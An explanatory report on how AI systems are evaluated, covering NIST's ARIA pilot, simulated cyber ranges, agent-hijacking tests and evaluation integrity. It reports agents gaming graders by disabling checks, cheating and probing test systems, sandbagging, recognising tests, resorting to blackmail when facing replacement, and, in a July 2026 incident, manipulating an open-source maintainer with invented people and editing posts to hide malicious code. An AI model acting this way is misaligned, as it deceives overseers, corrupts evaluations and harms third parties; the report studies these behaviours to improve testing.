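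In the television scenario, the typical field tester noticed no spoilers, but annotators gave the same conversations a guardrail score of 3.26. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *Draft NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, call this an "exposure-perception gap". Users may not recognise a spoiler for a series they haven't seen, or realise that a museum in their travel advice is invented. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the annotators' question also covers information wrongly withheld and the field testers' median may hide a minority who did notice spoilers. Still, the comparison shows why user satisfaction is a poor test for errors that users can't detect.

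### Can a spoiler stand in for a dangerous secret?

The draft plan gave dangerous biological materials as an example of what the spoilers represented. By August 2024 the evaluation plan had widened this to private data, intellectual property and dangerous materials. Both versions argue that a tester can remove the "what" of a risk and keep the "how".

Protecting spoilers resembles protecting dangerous information in some ways. A chatbot that has information about the end of a TV series and one that has information about a pathogen both have to answer harmless questions while withholding something, and a determined user can approach either secret indirectly, through role play or a string of innocent-looking questions. Spoilers are also convenient for testing because annotators can look up the plot and NIST can publish the conversations without helping anyone build a weapon.

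But spoilers differ from dangerous information in who sets the limit. Television viewers choose what they don't want to hear and want the chatbot to respect that, whereas the developer decides which dangerous information to withhold, often against the user's wishes. A field test of spoilers therefore measures accidental exposure, which is a nuisance for viewers but is not how someone would obtain instructions for a weapon.

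The safeguards differ too. Developers of leading models train them to refuse requests for help with weapons and may add separate filters. They have little reason to do this for the plot of *Friends*, so a chatbot in the pilot relied on whatever its makers added for the test. It could leak every spoiler and still refuse to discuss pathogens, or the reverse. The scale also differs, since one sentence can spoil a series, whereas making a weapon takes many correct steps and the skill to carry them out.

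The pilot used only the harmless tasks, so it did not test whether applications that leak spoilers also leak dangerous material. Testing the proxy directly would require running the same applications on both kinds of task, with the dangerous material under tight security. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge in the design document that NIST still has to establish, in each round of ARIA, how well the scenarios approximate the underlying risk.

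The spoiler test is probably most informative about risks that closely resemble it, such as a company's help-desk chatbot revealing one customer's file to another. That chatbot must also withhold information that it can otherwise use. Spoiler scores, whether good or bad, are weak evidence about risks involving biological weapons.

The other two scenarios have different problems. Pathfinder tests for confident falsehoods almost directly, since a false claim about a train is a real example of one, but its consequences are milder than those of a false claim about a drug. Meal Planner is meant to reveal whether a chatbot serves some groups worse than others, but 19 field testers are too few to compare groups. The design document's example for the pilot had four dimensions of risk, including fairness, but the published CoRIx scores cover only validity and reliability.

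### The October 2024 exercise and its unpublished report

Another part of ARIA used no stand-ins. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI, worked with NIST to recruit red teamers. In August, Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024) reported that anyone in the United States could enter an online round, and that those who did well would go on to an in-person event.

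*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Humane Intelligence staff, reports that 457 people enrolled in the online round. These volunteers attacked three language models in the television, meal and travel scenarios during September and October 2024. The 51 red teamers in NIST's results probably belonged to a separate round, since *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* dates their work to December 2024 and January 2025.

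The organisers drew on the 30 highest scorers for the in-person event and divided them into two teams. The teams met from 24 to 26 October at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security, in Arlington, Virginia. They targeted AI products from four owners, with abilities such as generating videos from text and answering questions about documents. They tried to produce real harms in six categories taken from NIST's list of generative AI risks, and also had to judge whether those categories were useful to red teamers.

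The teams found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on reporting by WIRED. The targets included Meta's Llama model and Synthesia's video avatar generator. Some systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. The participants also found some of NIST's categories too vague to apply.

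The figure of 139 is hard to interpret without knowing how many attacks the teams tried, how serious the successful ones were, or how similar two attacks had to be to count as one. It shows that the safeguards could be bypassed in many ways, but not how often an attacker would succeed or which product was safest.

A more specific finding was that Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when people asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other testers can try to reproduce this, and a developer can act on it. NIST ran its pilot entirely in English, so a chatbot could have kept every spoiler secret without revealing this weakness. Humane Intelligence later worked with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority on an exercise covering nine countries and languages, and Kennedy and colleagues report that the results supplied data for new benchmarks.

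NIST never published the report on the Arlington exercise. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had also been very difficult under President Biden. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment, so the political explanation rests largely on anonymous accounts. Kennedy and colleagues' paper identifies the organisers' partner only as an undisclosed part of the US government and does not list the vulnerabilities.

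The Decoder notes that company representatives attended the event, so the makers of the tested products had a chance to learn from it. Other organisations using the same products did not get the report, and neither did people who might have wanted to improve NIST's risk categories. In July 2025, the Trump administration called for much the same kind of red teaming in its AI action plan.

### ARIA since the pilot

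NIST had scheduled the first full evaluation for spring 2025. NIST explained in its FAQ that ARIA partly fulfilled an assignment in Executive Order 14110, but the order was no longer in force by that spring. The pilot report came out in November 2025, and NIST does not seem to have published results from a full evaluation since then.

The programme has instead moved towards helping others run such tests. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki, head of the NIST division responsible, says the agency sees a need for both general and context-specific evaluations. Future versions would let agencies and industries adjust the scores to the risks they are willing to accept. In September 2026 NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. The TEVV-Athlon draft, open for comment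 from August to October 2026, takes a similar approach. UMBC (2026) describes it as a way to build evaluations from separate events and tools, for systems that include AI agents.

Handing over the method makes sense, because a hospital knows its own risks better than NIST does and can test with its own staff. It could replace the spoiler with invented patient records, which resemble the information its chatbot must protect. That would remove much of the doubt about proxies, though the staff would still know they were in a test. Reva Schwartz, who is listed first on ARIA's design document, and colleagues have since called for evidence from real use.

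The hospital would also face the pilot's unsolved problems. It would need enough testers to see uncommon failures, and at least two annotators per conversation to measure how much they disagree. NIST is still working on how to carry measurement uncertainty up the tree, so for now the hospital would get a CoRIx score with no margin of error. If two chatbots scored 3.4 and 2.8, the hospital could not tell from those numbers whether the difference was real.

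## Simulated computer environments for testing AI agents

An AI agent can book a hotel, run a program or empty a bank account, whereas a chatbot in the ARIA pilot could recommend a bad hotel but not book it. Testers therefore need an environment where an agent can take such actions without affecting anything real. This may be a single isolated computer, a mock office with an inbox and a calendar, or a whole company network built from virtual machines.

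### How the environment works

A capture-the-flag task is one of the simplest examples. The tester hides a line of text, the flag, on a deliberately vulnerable server, and the agent has to break in and find it. The tester sets up two isolated machines, one for the agent to work from and one for it to attack. The agent gets a description of the task and some tools, typically a command line and a way to run Python programs. The model writes a command, and a program called a scaffold runs it and returns the output to the model, which then writes the next command. This repeats until the agent submits the right flag or uses up its budget.

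Testers often set the budget in tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Even millions of tokens can run out quickly, because the model rereads its earlier work at each step and the rereading counts toward the budget. A long task can also produce more text than the model can take in at once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had the model replace older parts of its record with a summary once the text passed 130,000 tokens. A poor summary could leave out a password the agent had already found, so summarizing can affect the score.

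A grader then decides whether the agent succeeded. For a flag, it only compares two strings. For a programming task, it can run prepared tests on the agent's code. McFadyen and colleagues used a second language model to grade written answers. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the UK's AISI also gives credit for intermediate checkpoints and analyses the log of what the agent did, because a plain pass or fail doesn't show how far the agent got.

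Researchers can often learn why an agent got its score by reading the log of its run. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes AISI's review of 6,390 logs, which found quality problems such as refusals and faulty tool use. An agent that refuses a task and one that lacks the skill for it both score zero, but the first might succeed if somebody reworded the request. Cheating can also make scores too high, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

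Many testers assemble these parts with Inspect, a toolkit that AISI released as open source in April 2024. In August 2025, AISI added tools for isolating agents. McFadyen and colleagues ran their experiments in Inspect, and CAISI in the US has connected its agent-hijacking tests to it. Shared code makes it easier for one laboratory to rerun another's test, although each laboratory still chooses its own budget, tools and number of attempts.

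### From single servers to a company network

In 2023, the best models could handle cyber tasks suited to a person with less than a year's experience. By 2025, according to AISI, they had begun to complete tasks that typically need ten years or more. Capture-the-flag tasks were becoming too easy, and they had never closely resembled a real intrusion. Ghanem lists the differences: the tasks mostly run on Linux servers, while companies also use Windows; the few machines involved can usually all reach each other; there are hardly any false leads; and nobody is watching for intruders. Much of a real attack consists of exploring an unfamiliar network. This is too boring for a contest between human players, but it is useful to observe in an AI agent.

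AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, simulated networks on which testers can observe a whole attack. It runs many virtual machines on powerful physical servers and separates them with firewalls. The machines can have different operating systems and unpatched commercial software, and a document on one machine may contain a clue about another. Building a range requires people who know how to run and defend company networks, and Ghanem suspects that good ranges are scarce because those people are busy defending real networks.

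One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first exploration to control of the whole network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the range has four subnetworks and about 20 machines, and estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The attacker starts with access to the network, as if someone had tricked an employee into revealing a password. AISI planted the vulnerabilities along the route, so it knows a solution exists and can count how many steps each agent completes.

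In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it finished 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps across all 10. The seven unfinished runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, not far above the overall average of 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished 2 of 10 runs, according to gentic.news. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 by mid-May.

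Ten runs are too few to rank these models by how often they finish. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, a range that includes the other two models' results. The evidence that models had reached a new level of capability is stronger, because no earlier model had ever finished.

Step counts use more of the data, but they are hard to interpret when an agent gets stuck. AISI notes that a stalled agent may lack the hacking skill for a particular step or may have lost track of a long plan. A difficult early step also prevents testers from seeing how the agent would handle later ones. In April, Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure was poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer version solved that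 range too, in 3 of 10 runs.

### Zero Energy, a range with no planted route

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) explains that the range has stronger security than The Last Ones and that AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. If every model had failed, AISI therefore could not have told whether the models were too weak or the network had no usable flaw.

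Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build the network and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its architecture. Separate systems manage the accounts for ordinary staff, administrators and researchers. The agent started with a connection to the network but no login details. Its only guidance was its objective, to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows computers.

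| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Much of the news coverage led with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) also reports the median time and cost, which are about three times as high. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but it could still fail occasionally, since a true success rate of 74% would be within the 95% confidence interval.

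The range took five months to design, build and secure, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. The success rate can no longer show whether a later model is better than GPT-6.2 Astra, but time and cost still can. GPT-6.2 Astra's time and cost were each about two fifths or less of GPT-6 Astra's.

Perhaps the more important finding, from the logs, is that both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges, where an agent could make considerable progress by recognising known weaknesses. This behaviour makes the result harder to dismiss as recall of published attacks.

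### Which way the simplifications bias the result

Zero Energy differs from a working company in several ways. Most of them made the attack easier, but not all.

| Feature of the test | Effect on the agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| No security team watching or responding | Raises it, because nobody could cut off the intruder |
| A Windows protection for passwords and other secrets switched off, and updates from before September 2026 | Raises it compared with a fully protected and updated company |
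| A router set up wrongly | Raises it, because the agent could skip part of the break-in |
| The models' own cyber safeguards switched off | Raises it compared with public use of the same models |
| A small network with no cloud services or real users | Unclear, because there were fewer ways in but also less to search |
| No internet access and no human helper | Probably lowers it |

The lack of a security team may matter most. In April, AISI warned that its ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise agents for setting off alerts, so agents had no reason to avoid detection. Zero Energy added automatic protection on individual computers, but still had nobody to investigate alerts. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted more than 15 hours, which would give an attentive security team plenty of time to respond. The simulation is closer to reality for companies where nobody checks alerts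 over the weekend.

AISI had intended the agents to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but the router error let an agent disguise its connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected services directly. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) compares this to starting with a foothold that someone else has gained. The error can't fully explain the result, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and never succeeded. Even so, the test is better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can get in.

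OpenAI has already rated both Astra models "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework, and AISI considers its results to support the rating. One criterion for that level is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from beginning to end, given only a high-level goal. The runs strongly support most of that description, but the beginning of the attack was easier than AISI intended. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start with an existing foothold.

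AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since better scaffolds, larger budgets or human help could improve them. That seems right for an unmonitored network of this kind, but against a company with active defenders the models might do better or worse than in the simulation. AISI said in April that it would also track how AI-assisted searches for vulnerabilities perform on real systems, which could provide a real-world comparison for the simulated results.

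### How the compute budget changes measured ability

Testers cap an agent's token budget to keep tests affordable and comparable. The cap once made little difference, because models soon lost track of the task and wasted any extra tokens. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published work suggesting that the cap now affects results on cyber tasks.

McFadyen and colleagues then examined up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with five attempts at each task in each set-up. Instead of one score, they calculated a curve. For tasks with a right answer, its height at a budget of t tokens is

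success at t = runs that had succeeded by t tokens / all runs

Suppose an agent makes five attempts at a task and succeeds after 2 million, 6 million and 40 million tokens in three of them, but never succeeds in the other two. Its success rate is 40% with a cap of 10 million tokens per attempt and 60% with a cap of 50 million, although neither the model nor the task has changed.

On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, the effect of a larger budget varied widely.

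| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

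The two software benchmarks already had large budgets, so they had less to gain from an increase. HealthBench's budget was tiny, yet increasing it more than 600-fold made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and has a margin of error of ±11 points.

In the cyber tests, all ten models were still improving on capture-the-flag tasks when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it had reached the limit of its ability, and Mythos Preview probably because it had already completed most of the steps.

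The study sets a low threshold for "still improving". It requires a gain of one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens, so the last doubling of the budget needed to add only about 0.3 points. A curve above that threshold shows that the test did not find the model's limit, but the limit could still be close.

Part of the measured gain also comes from extra guesses. An agent could submit up to 999 answers, and the researchers counted a run as a success if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the agent learned after each one whether it was correct, and 9.3 points when it did not. A hacker gets that kind of feedback in real life, because a stolen password either works or fails, but a patient with a medical question does not. Even the 9.3-point gain would help only a user who knew which of the different answers to believe. When the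 researchers scored only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

A sensible budget depends on which attackers the tester is worried about. According to AISI, an attempt at The Last Ones with 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 in July 2026 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, which many criminals could afford. It cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight models that anyone can download and run. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. This may be less of an advantage than it seems, because DeepSeek got less far than Sonnet 4.5, and McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget among separate attempts helped least on tasks where an agent builds on its earlier work in the same environment.

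A low cap can also make AI progress look slower than it is, because newer models usually make better use of a large budget than older ones do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* makes this point about agent tests in general. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish the whole curve of performance against budget and compare generations of models over the same range of budgets. This costs more than producing a single score, but tests run at the largest budget also provide the data for the smaller ones.

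The results also depend on the type of task. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the ranges, it matched a model that was almost seven months older. The two tests would therefore give a government different estimates of how long defenders have to prepare, though AISI trusts the range comparison less because it has only a few ranges.

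### Joint tests by several countries

These choices make it harder for institutes in different countries to use each other's results. In July 2025, AISI reported on an international joint exercise to improve methods for testing agents. The exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Laboratories have more settings to agree on for an agent test than for a question-and-answer test, including the tools they provide, the time they allow and the point at which they count a task as complete.

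Testing agents in more than one language adds to the difficulty. Translating the questions may be enough to test a chatbot, but testing an agent may also require translating the emails and files it reads, the messages its tools return and the instructions to the grader. If the score then falls, the agent may be weaker in that language, the translated task may be harder, or the grader may be less accurate. Testers can separate these explanations only by reading logs with people who know the language.

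Common rules for agents are still at an early stage, and the international benchmark guide does not cover agents. Meanwhile, institutes can test models together. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China, and found that it trailed the leading closed US models on cyber capability.

### Hijacking an agent in a simulated office

In a cyber range the agent is the attacker, but an agent with access to someone's email can also be attacked. It has to follow its owner's instructions and treat everything in the inbox only as information. But the underlying model receives both as text in a single input and may not distinguish them. In agent hijacking, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in an email, file or web page that the agent is likely to read.

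AgentDojo, a free testing framework from researchers at ETH Zurich, simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging application Slack. Each test pairs an ordinary task, such as dealing with a message, with a malicious one that an attacker has planted in the data. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes experiments with an agent based on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In AgentDojo tests, that model had been among the best at resisting hijacking. CAISI's staff first fixed bugs in AgentDojo, then added more serious malicious tasks, including running an untrusted program, sending out large amounts of user data and emailing deceptive links to the owner's contacts. They often got the agent to carry these out.

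The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and AISI then developed new attacks against this model using a random subset of the workspace tasks. On tasks they had set aside, the new attacks succeeded 81% of the time. They also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker would not need to know much about the specific setting.

The model is more than two years old, so neither percentage is a good estimate for current agents. But the gap between them shows that a tester who used only the published attacks would have reported that the agent was fairly secure, when a determined attacker would soon have found that it was not. Dioptra's tests with altered images have the same weakness.

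CAISI also examined five malicious tasks separately and found that attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. The least harmful task was sending an innocuous email to a stranger, and the most elaborate was stealing the owner's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average counts all five equally, but CAISI found that data theft rarely succeeded and would do great damage, while getting an agent to run a malicious program was both easy and serious. A company would therefore learn more from each task's success rate and likely loss than from the average.

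Most tests of this kind try each attack once, although an attacker can send the same email many times at almost no cost. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works 1% of the time would then have a 22% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts. One that works 57% of the time would be almost certain to succeed within ten. The measured average reached only 80%, so the agent was more vulnerable on some tasks than on others. For example, the average would be 80% if attacks eventually succeeded nearly always on four tasks and almost never on a fifth. For the agent's owner, a task on which 25 attempts have failed is much safer than one on which only the first is known to have failed.

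These rates measure only the chance that an agent is hijacked once it has read the hostile text. In a real office, a spam filter might remove the email, or the owner might notice something odd after the third copy.

A public competition can supply far more attempts than an institute's staff. Participants in one contest made more than 250,000 attacks on 13 models, or about 19,000 per model if spread evenly. That is enough to expose a weakness that appears once in several thousand attempts, which 25 attempts would almost certainly miss. The successful attacks are more useful than the contest's success rate, because a tester can rerun them in a simulated office whenever a developer changes the model. The success rate is harder to use because it depends on the participants' skill and on how often they repeat a trick that has already worked.

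## When the tested system cheats, recognises the test or acts outside it

A simulated environment gives a sound estimate of risk only if the agent does the task the tester intended, behaves as it would in real use and stays inside the simulation. Capable agents have broken each of these conditions, causing some tests to overestimate risk and others to underestimate it.

### How agents cheat

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the tester implemented it. Staff at CAISI, where both work, built an AI tool to search the logs of past agent tests, then checked each successful case by hand. They found two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that reveals the answer and would not be available in the real situation. Because this happens during the test, it can affect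 even a benchmark newer than the model. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the automatic scoring program without doing the task.

| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of logs with a success due to cheating (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
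| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to fit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (known software flaws) | Crashed the target without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

Cybench's 40 puzzles come from past contests, and contestants have posted solutions to many of them. CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a puzzle by looking up a posted solution, and one in which the older o3 did. On CVE-Bench, an agent has to use a particular flaw to cause some effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. GPT-4o instead overwhelmed one server by sending it endless random data. The scoring program checked only whether the server had stopped responding, so it recorded a success.

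The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are real bugs from open-source software, and an agent passes a task if its fix passes a set of tests. OpenAI's o4-mini passed 5 of the 498 tasks by overfitting, meaning that its code passed the tests but clearly would not have solved the problem. In one task, a check in the program failed under certain conditions, and the model disabled the check. All five cases came from o4-mini, so its own rate was 1%, while the 0.2% in the table is an average over five models.

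When cheating inflates a capability score, risk estimates based on that score are usually too high. An agent that copies a flag from a walkthrough has shown that it can search the web, but a company's network has no published walkthrough to find. The crashed server is a less clear case. GPT-4o did not show that it could exploit the flaw, but crashing the server would be enough for a criminal who wants a website offline.

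Correcting the score for cheating afterwards is not straightforward either. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50 of 100 runs, 10 of them by cheating. If the tester counts those 10 as failures, the score falls from 50% to 40%. That may be too low, because the agent might have solved some of those tasks honestly if there had been no shortcut. The tester can find out by closing the shortcut and running those tasks again.

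### What log reviews can miss

Failed attempts to cheat are far more common than successful ones. Every model in CAISI's Cybench logs tried at least once to guess a flag, and none guessed right. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported on attempts as well as successes. AISI counts any action outside the task's scope or against its rules that the agent takes as a shortcut to its goal. An AI monitor read the logs, and AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

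All five models cheated in some of their runs. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's cheating rate at 14.1%, or about 67 runs. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter more than raw ability. Common tactics included searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines that were not the target and probing the test software for the answer.

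When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning, which testers often read to understand an agent's choices, frequently did not mention the cheating. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

AISI also reviews the logs by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes, and to its knowledge no cheating has inflated a published result. This is reassuring only about cheating that reviewers can recognise. Manual review takes time, and cheating can still spoil a test. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

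CAISI recommends that evaluators review logs with the help of AI tools, close loopholes, state the rules in the prompt and agree for each benchmark on what agents may use, such as the internet. AISI would also like developers to train models not to cheat, but it notes that people reported this behaviour in leading models more than a year earlier, so training it away may not be easy. For capability scores, closing loopholes seems the best of these remedies, because it works even when reviewers miss something. But it also prevents testers from learning how the model behaves when a shortcut is available. That behaviour is a risk in its own right, so testers who want to measure both it and capability need two versions of the task, one with the shortcut and one without.

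Cheating matters for more than its effect on the score. In one case, AISI accidentally set a task that no agent could solve, and the model under test kept trying to cheat. It eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage.

### What an agent can learn about its testers

An agent may also work out that it is being tested and change its behaviour. In April 2026, AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. AISI placed the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing, and asked it to find out as much as it could about how and why it was there.

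OpenClaw identified AISI by name, inferred an employee's full name and worked out which cloud company supplied the computers. It used a list of more than a thousand model names to put together an accurate timeline of AISI's research. It also concluded that it was being evaluated. AISI tried to hide the clues after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information.

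AISI had told the agent to investigate, so the experiment shows what an agent can discover but not how often agents look without being told to. Deleting every clue may not help, because an empty environment is also a sign of a test. An office computer in real use has years of old files and half-finished emails.

Models can suspect that they are being tested without such investigation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The accompanying paper by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

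The 96% figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test. It does not show that the model believed this or could tell tests from real work. To interpret the figure, a tester would need to know how often the model has the same thought during real work. If that rate were also 96%, the thought would not distinguish tests from real work, and the model's behaviour in tests might carry over to real use quite well.

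### Is good behaviour under suspicion evidence of safety?

The worry is that a safe model and an unsafe one may behave alike when they suspect a test. Suppose that a tester starts with a 20% probability that a model is unsafe. Let s be the chance that a safe model behaves well in a single test, and u the same chance for an unsafe model. After n independent tests with no bad behaviour, the probability that the model is unsafe is

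0.2 × uⁿ / (0.2 × uⁿ + 0.8 × sⁿ)

Suppose a safe model behaves well in 99% of tests, and the tester initially puts the probability that the model is unsafe at 20%. If an unsafe model does not recognise tests and behaves well in 60% of them, ten clean tests reduce that probability to about 0.2%. If it does recognise tests and behaves well in 98% of them, the same ten results reduce the probability only to about 18%, and more tests of the same kind would lower it very slowly. A tester who wrongly assumes that the model did not recognise the tests will therefore underestimate the risk.

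OpenAI accepts a version of this argument. In September 2026 it amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its account of the model's testing, to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

Capability scores can come out too low for a similar reason. A model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform to seem less capable, which researchers call sandbagging. Kovacs (2026) reports that OpenAI has found something close to this, in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*. The model quietly underperformed on safety research tasks such as red teaming, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. Whatever the model's reason, a tester who took those results at face value would underestimate what it can do. AISI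 has been preparing for this kind of problem, and its *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes simulations of models that help with safety research inside AI companies.

One reply to the argument is that suspicion may not be what makes a model behave well, which researchers can test. Anthropic looked for signs of suspicion in the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found them in about 29% of its main behavioural tests, even where the model wrote nothing about a test. When the researchers suppressed those signals, the model behaved somewhat worse, so suspicion probably accounted for part of its good behaviour. The experiment can't rule out forms of suspicion that the researchers didn't know how to detect, or side effects of the suppression itself.

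Another reply is that a model that always suspects a test may also behave well in real use, because it can never be sure that nobody is checking. This might work for a while, but safety would then depend on the model's uncertainty, and a long task with real customers and real money would give the model plenty of evidence that it was not in a test.

Testers can also monitor models in actual use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic gave the model a 24-hour alignment review before wider use inside the company, and that the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. The institute concludes that testing before release is necessary but should not be the main means of control. That seems the strongest reply, although it means conceding most of the original point.

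Suspicion can also make the estimate of risk too high, if a model behaves badly because it thinks nothing in the scenario is real. Critics have made a related complaint about contrived tests, such as an Anthropic study in which models facing replacement resorted to blackmail. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, a researcher named Lynch acknowledges that the team kept closing off the model's other options, but points out that it could always have accepted being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger emphasises that the study was a stress test and did not represent normal use. On that reading, the study shows that models can resort to blackmail, but not how often they would do so elsewhere.

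### AISI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents in a routine AISI test acted against people who had nothing to do with it. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that staff were comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, which a human attacker would have, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped the evaluation and isolated the machines within about an hour.

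AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent malicious files to real people and left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task. Later agents found these messages and reused accounts it had left behind.

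The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But AISI acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on an alert person rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

| | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Other five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 | 44 |
| Runs with unsanctioned actions | 9 | 1 | 0 |
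| Share | 21% | 3% | 0% |

If the 43 runs had been independent, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5's 21% rate would be about 10% to 36%. The true uncertainty is larger because some agents built on what earlier ones had left online. The 21% rate also does not estimate how often the model would do this for an ordinary user, because the public could not use it in this configuration. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

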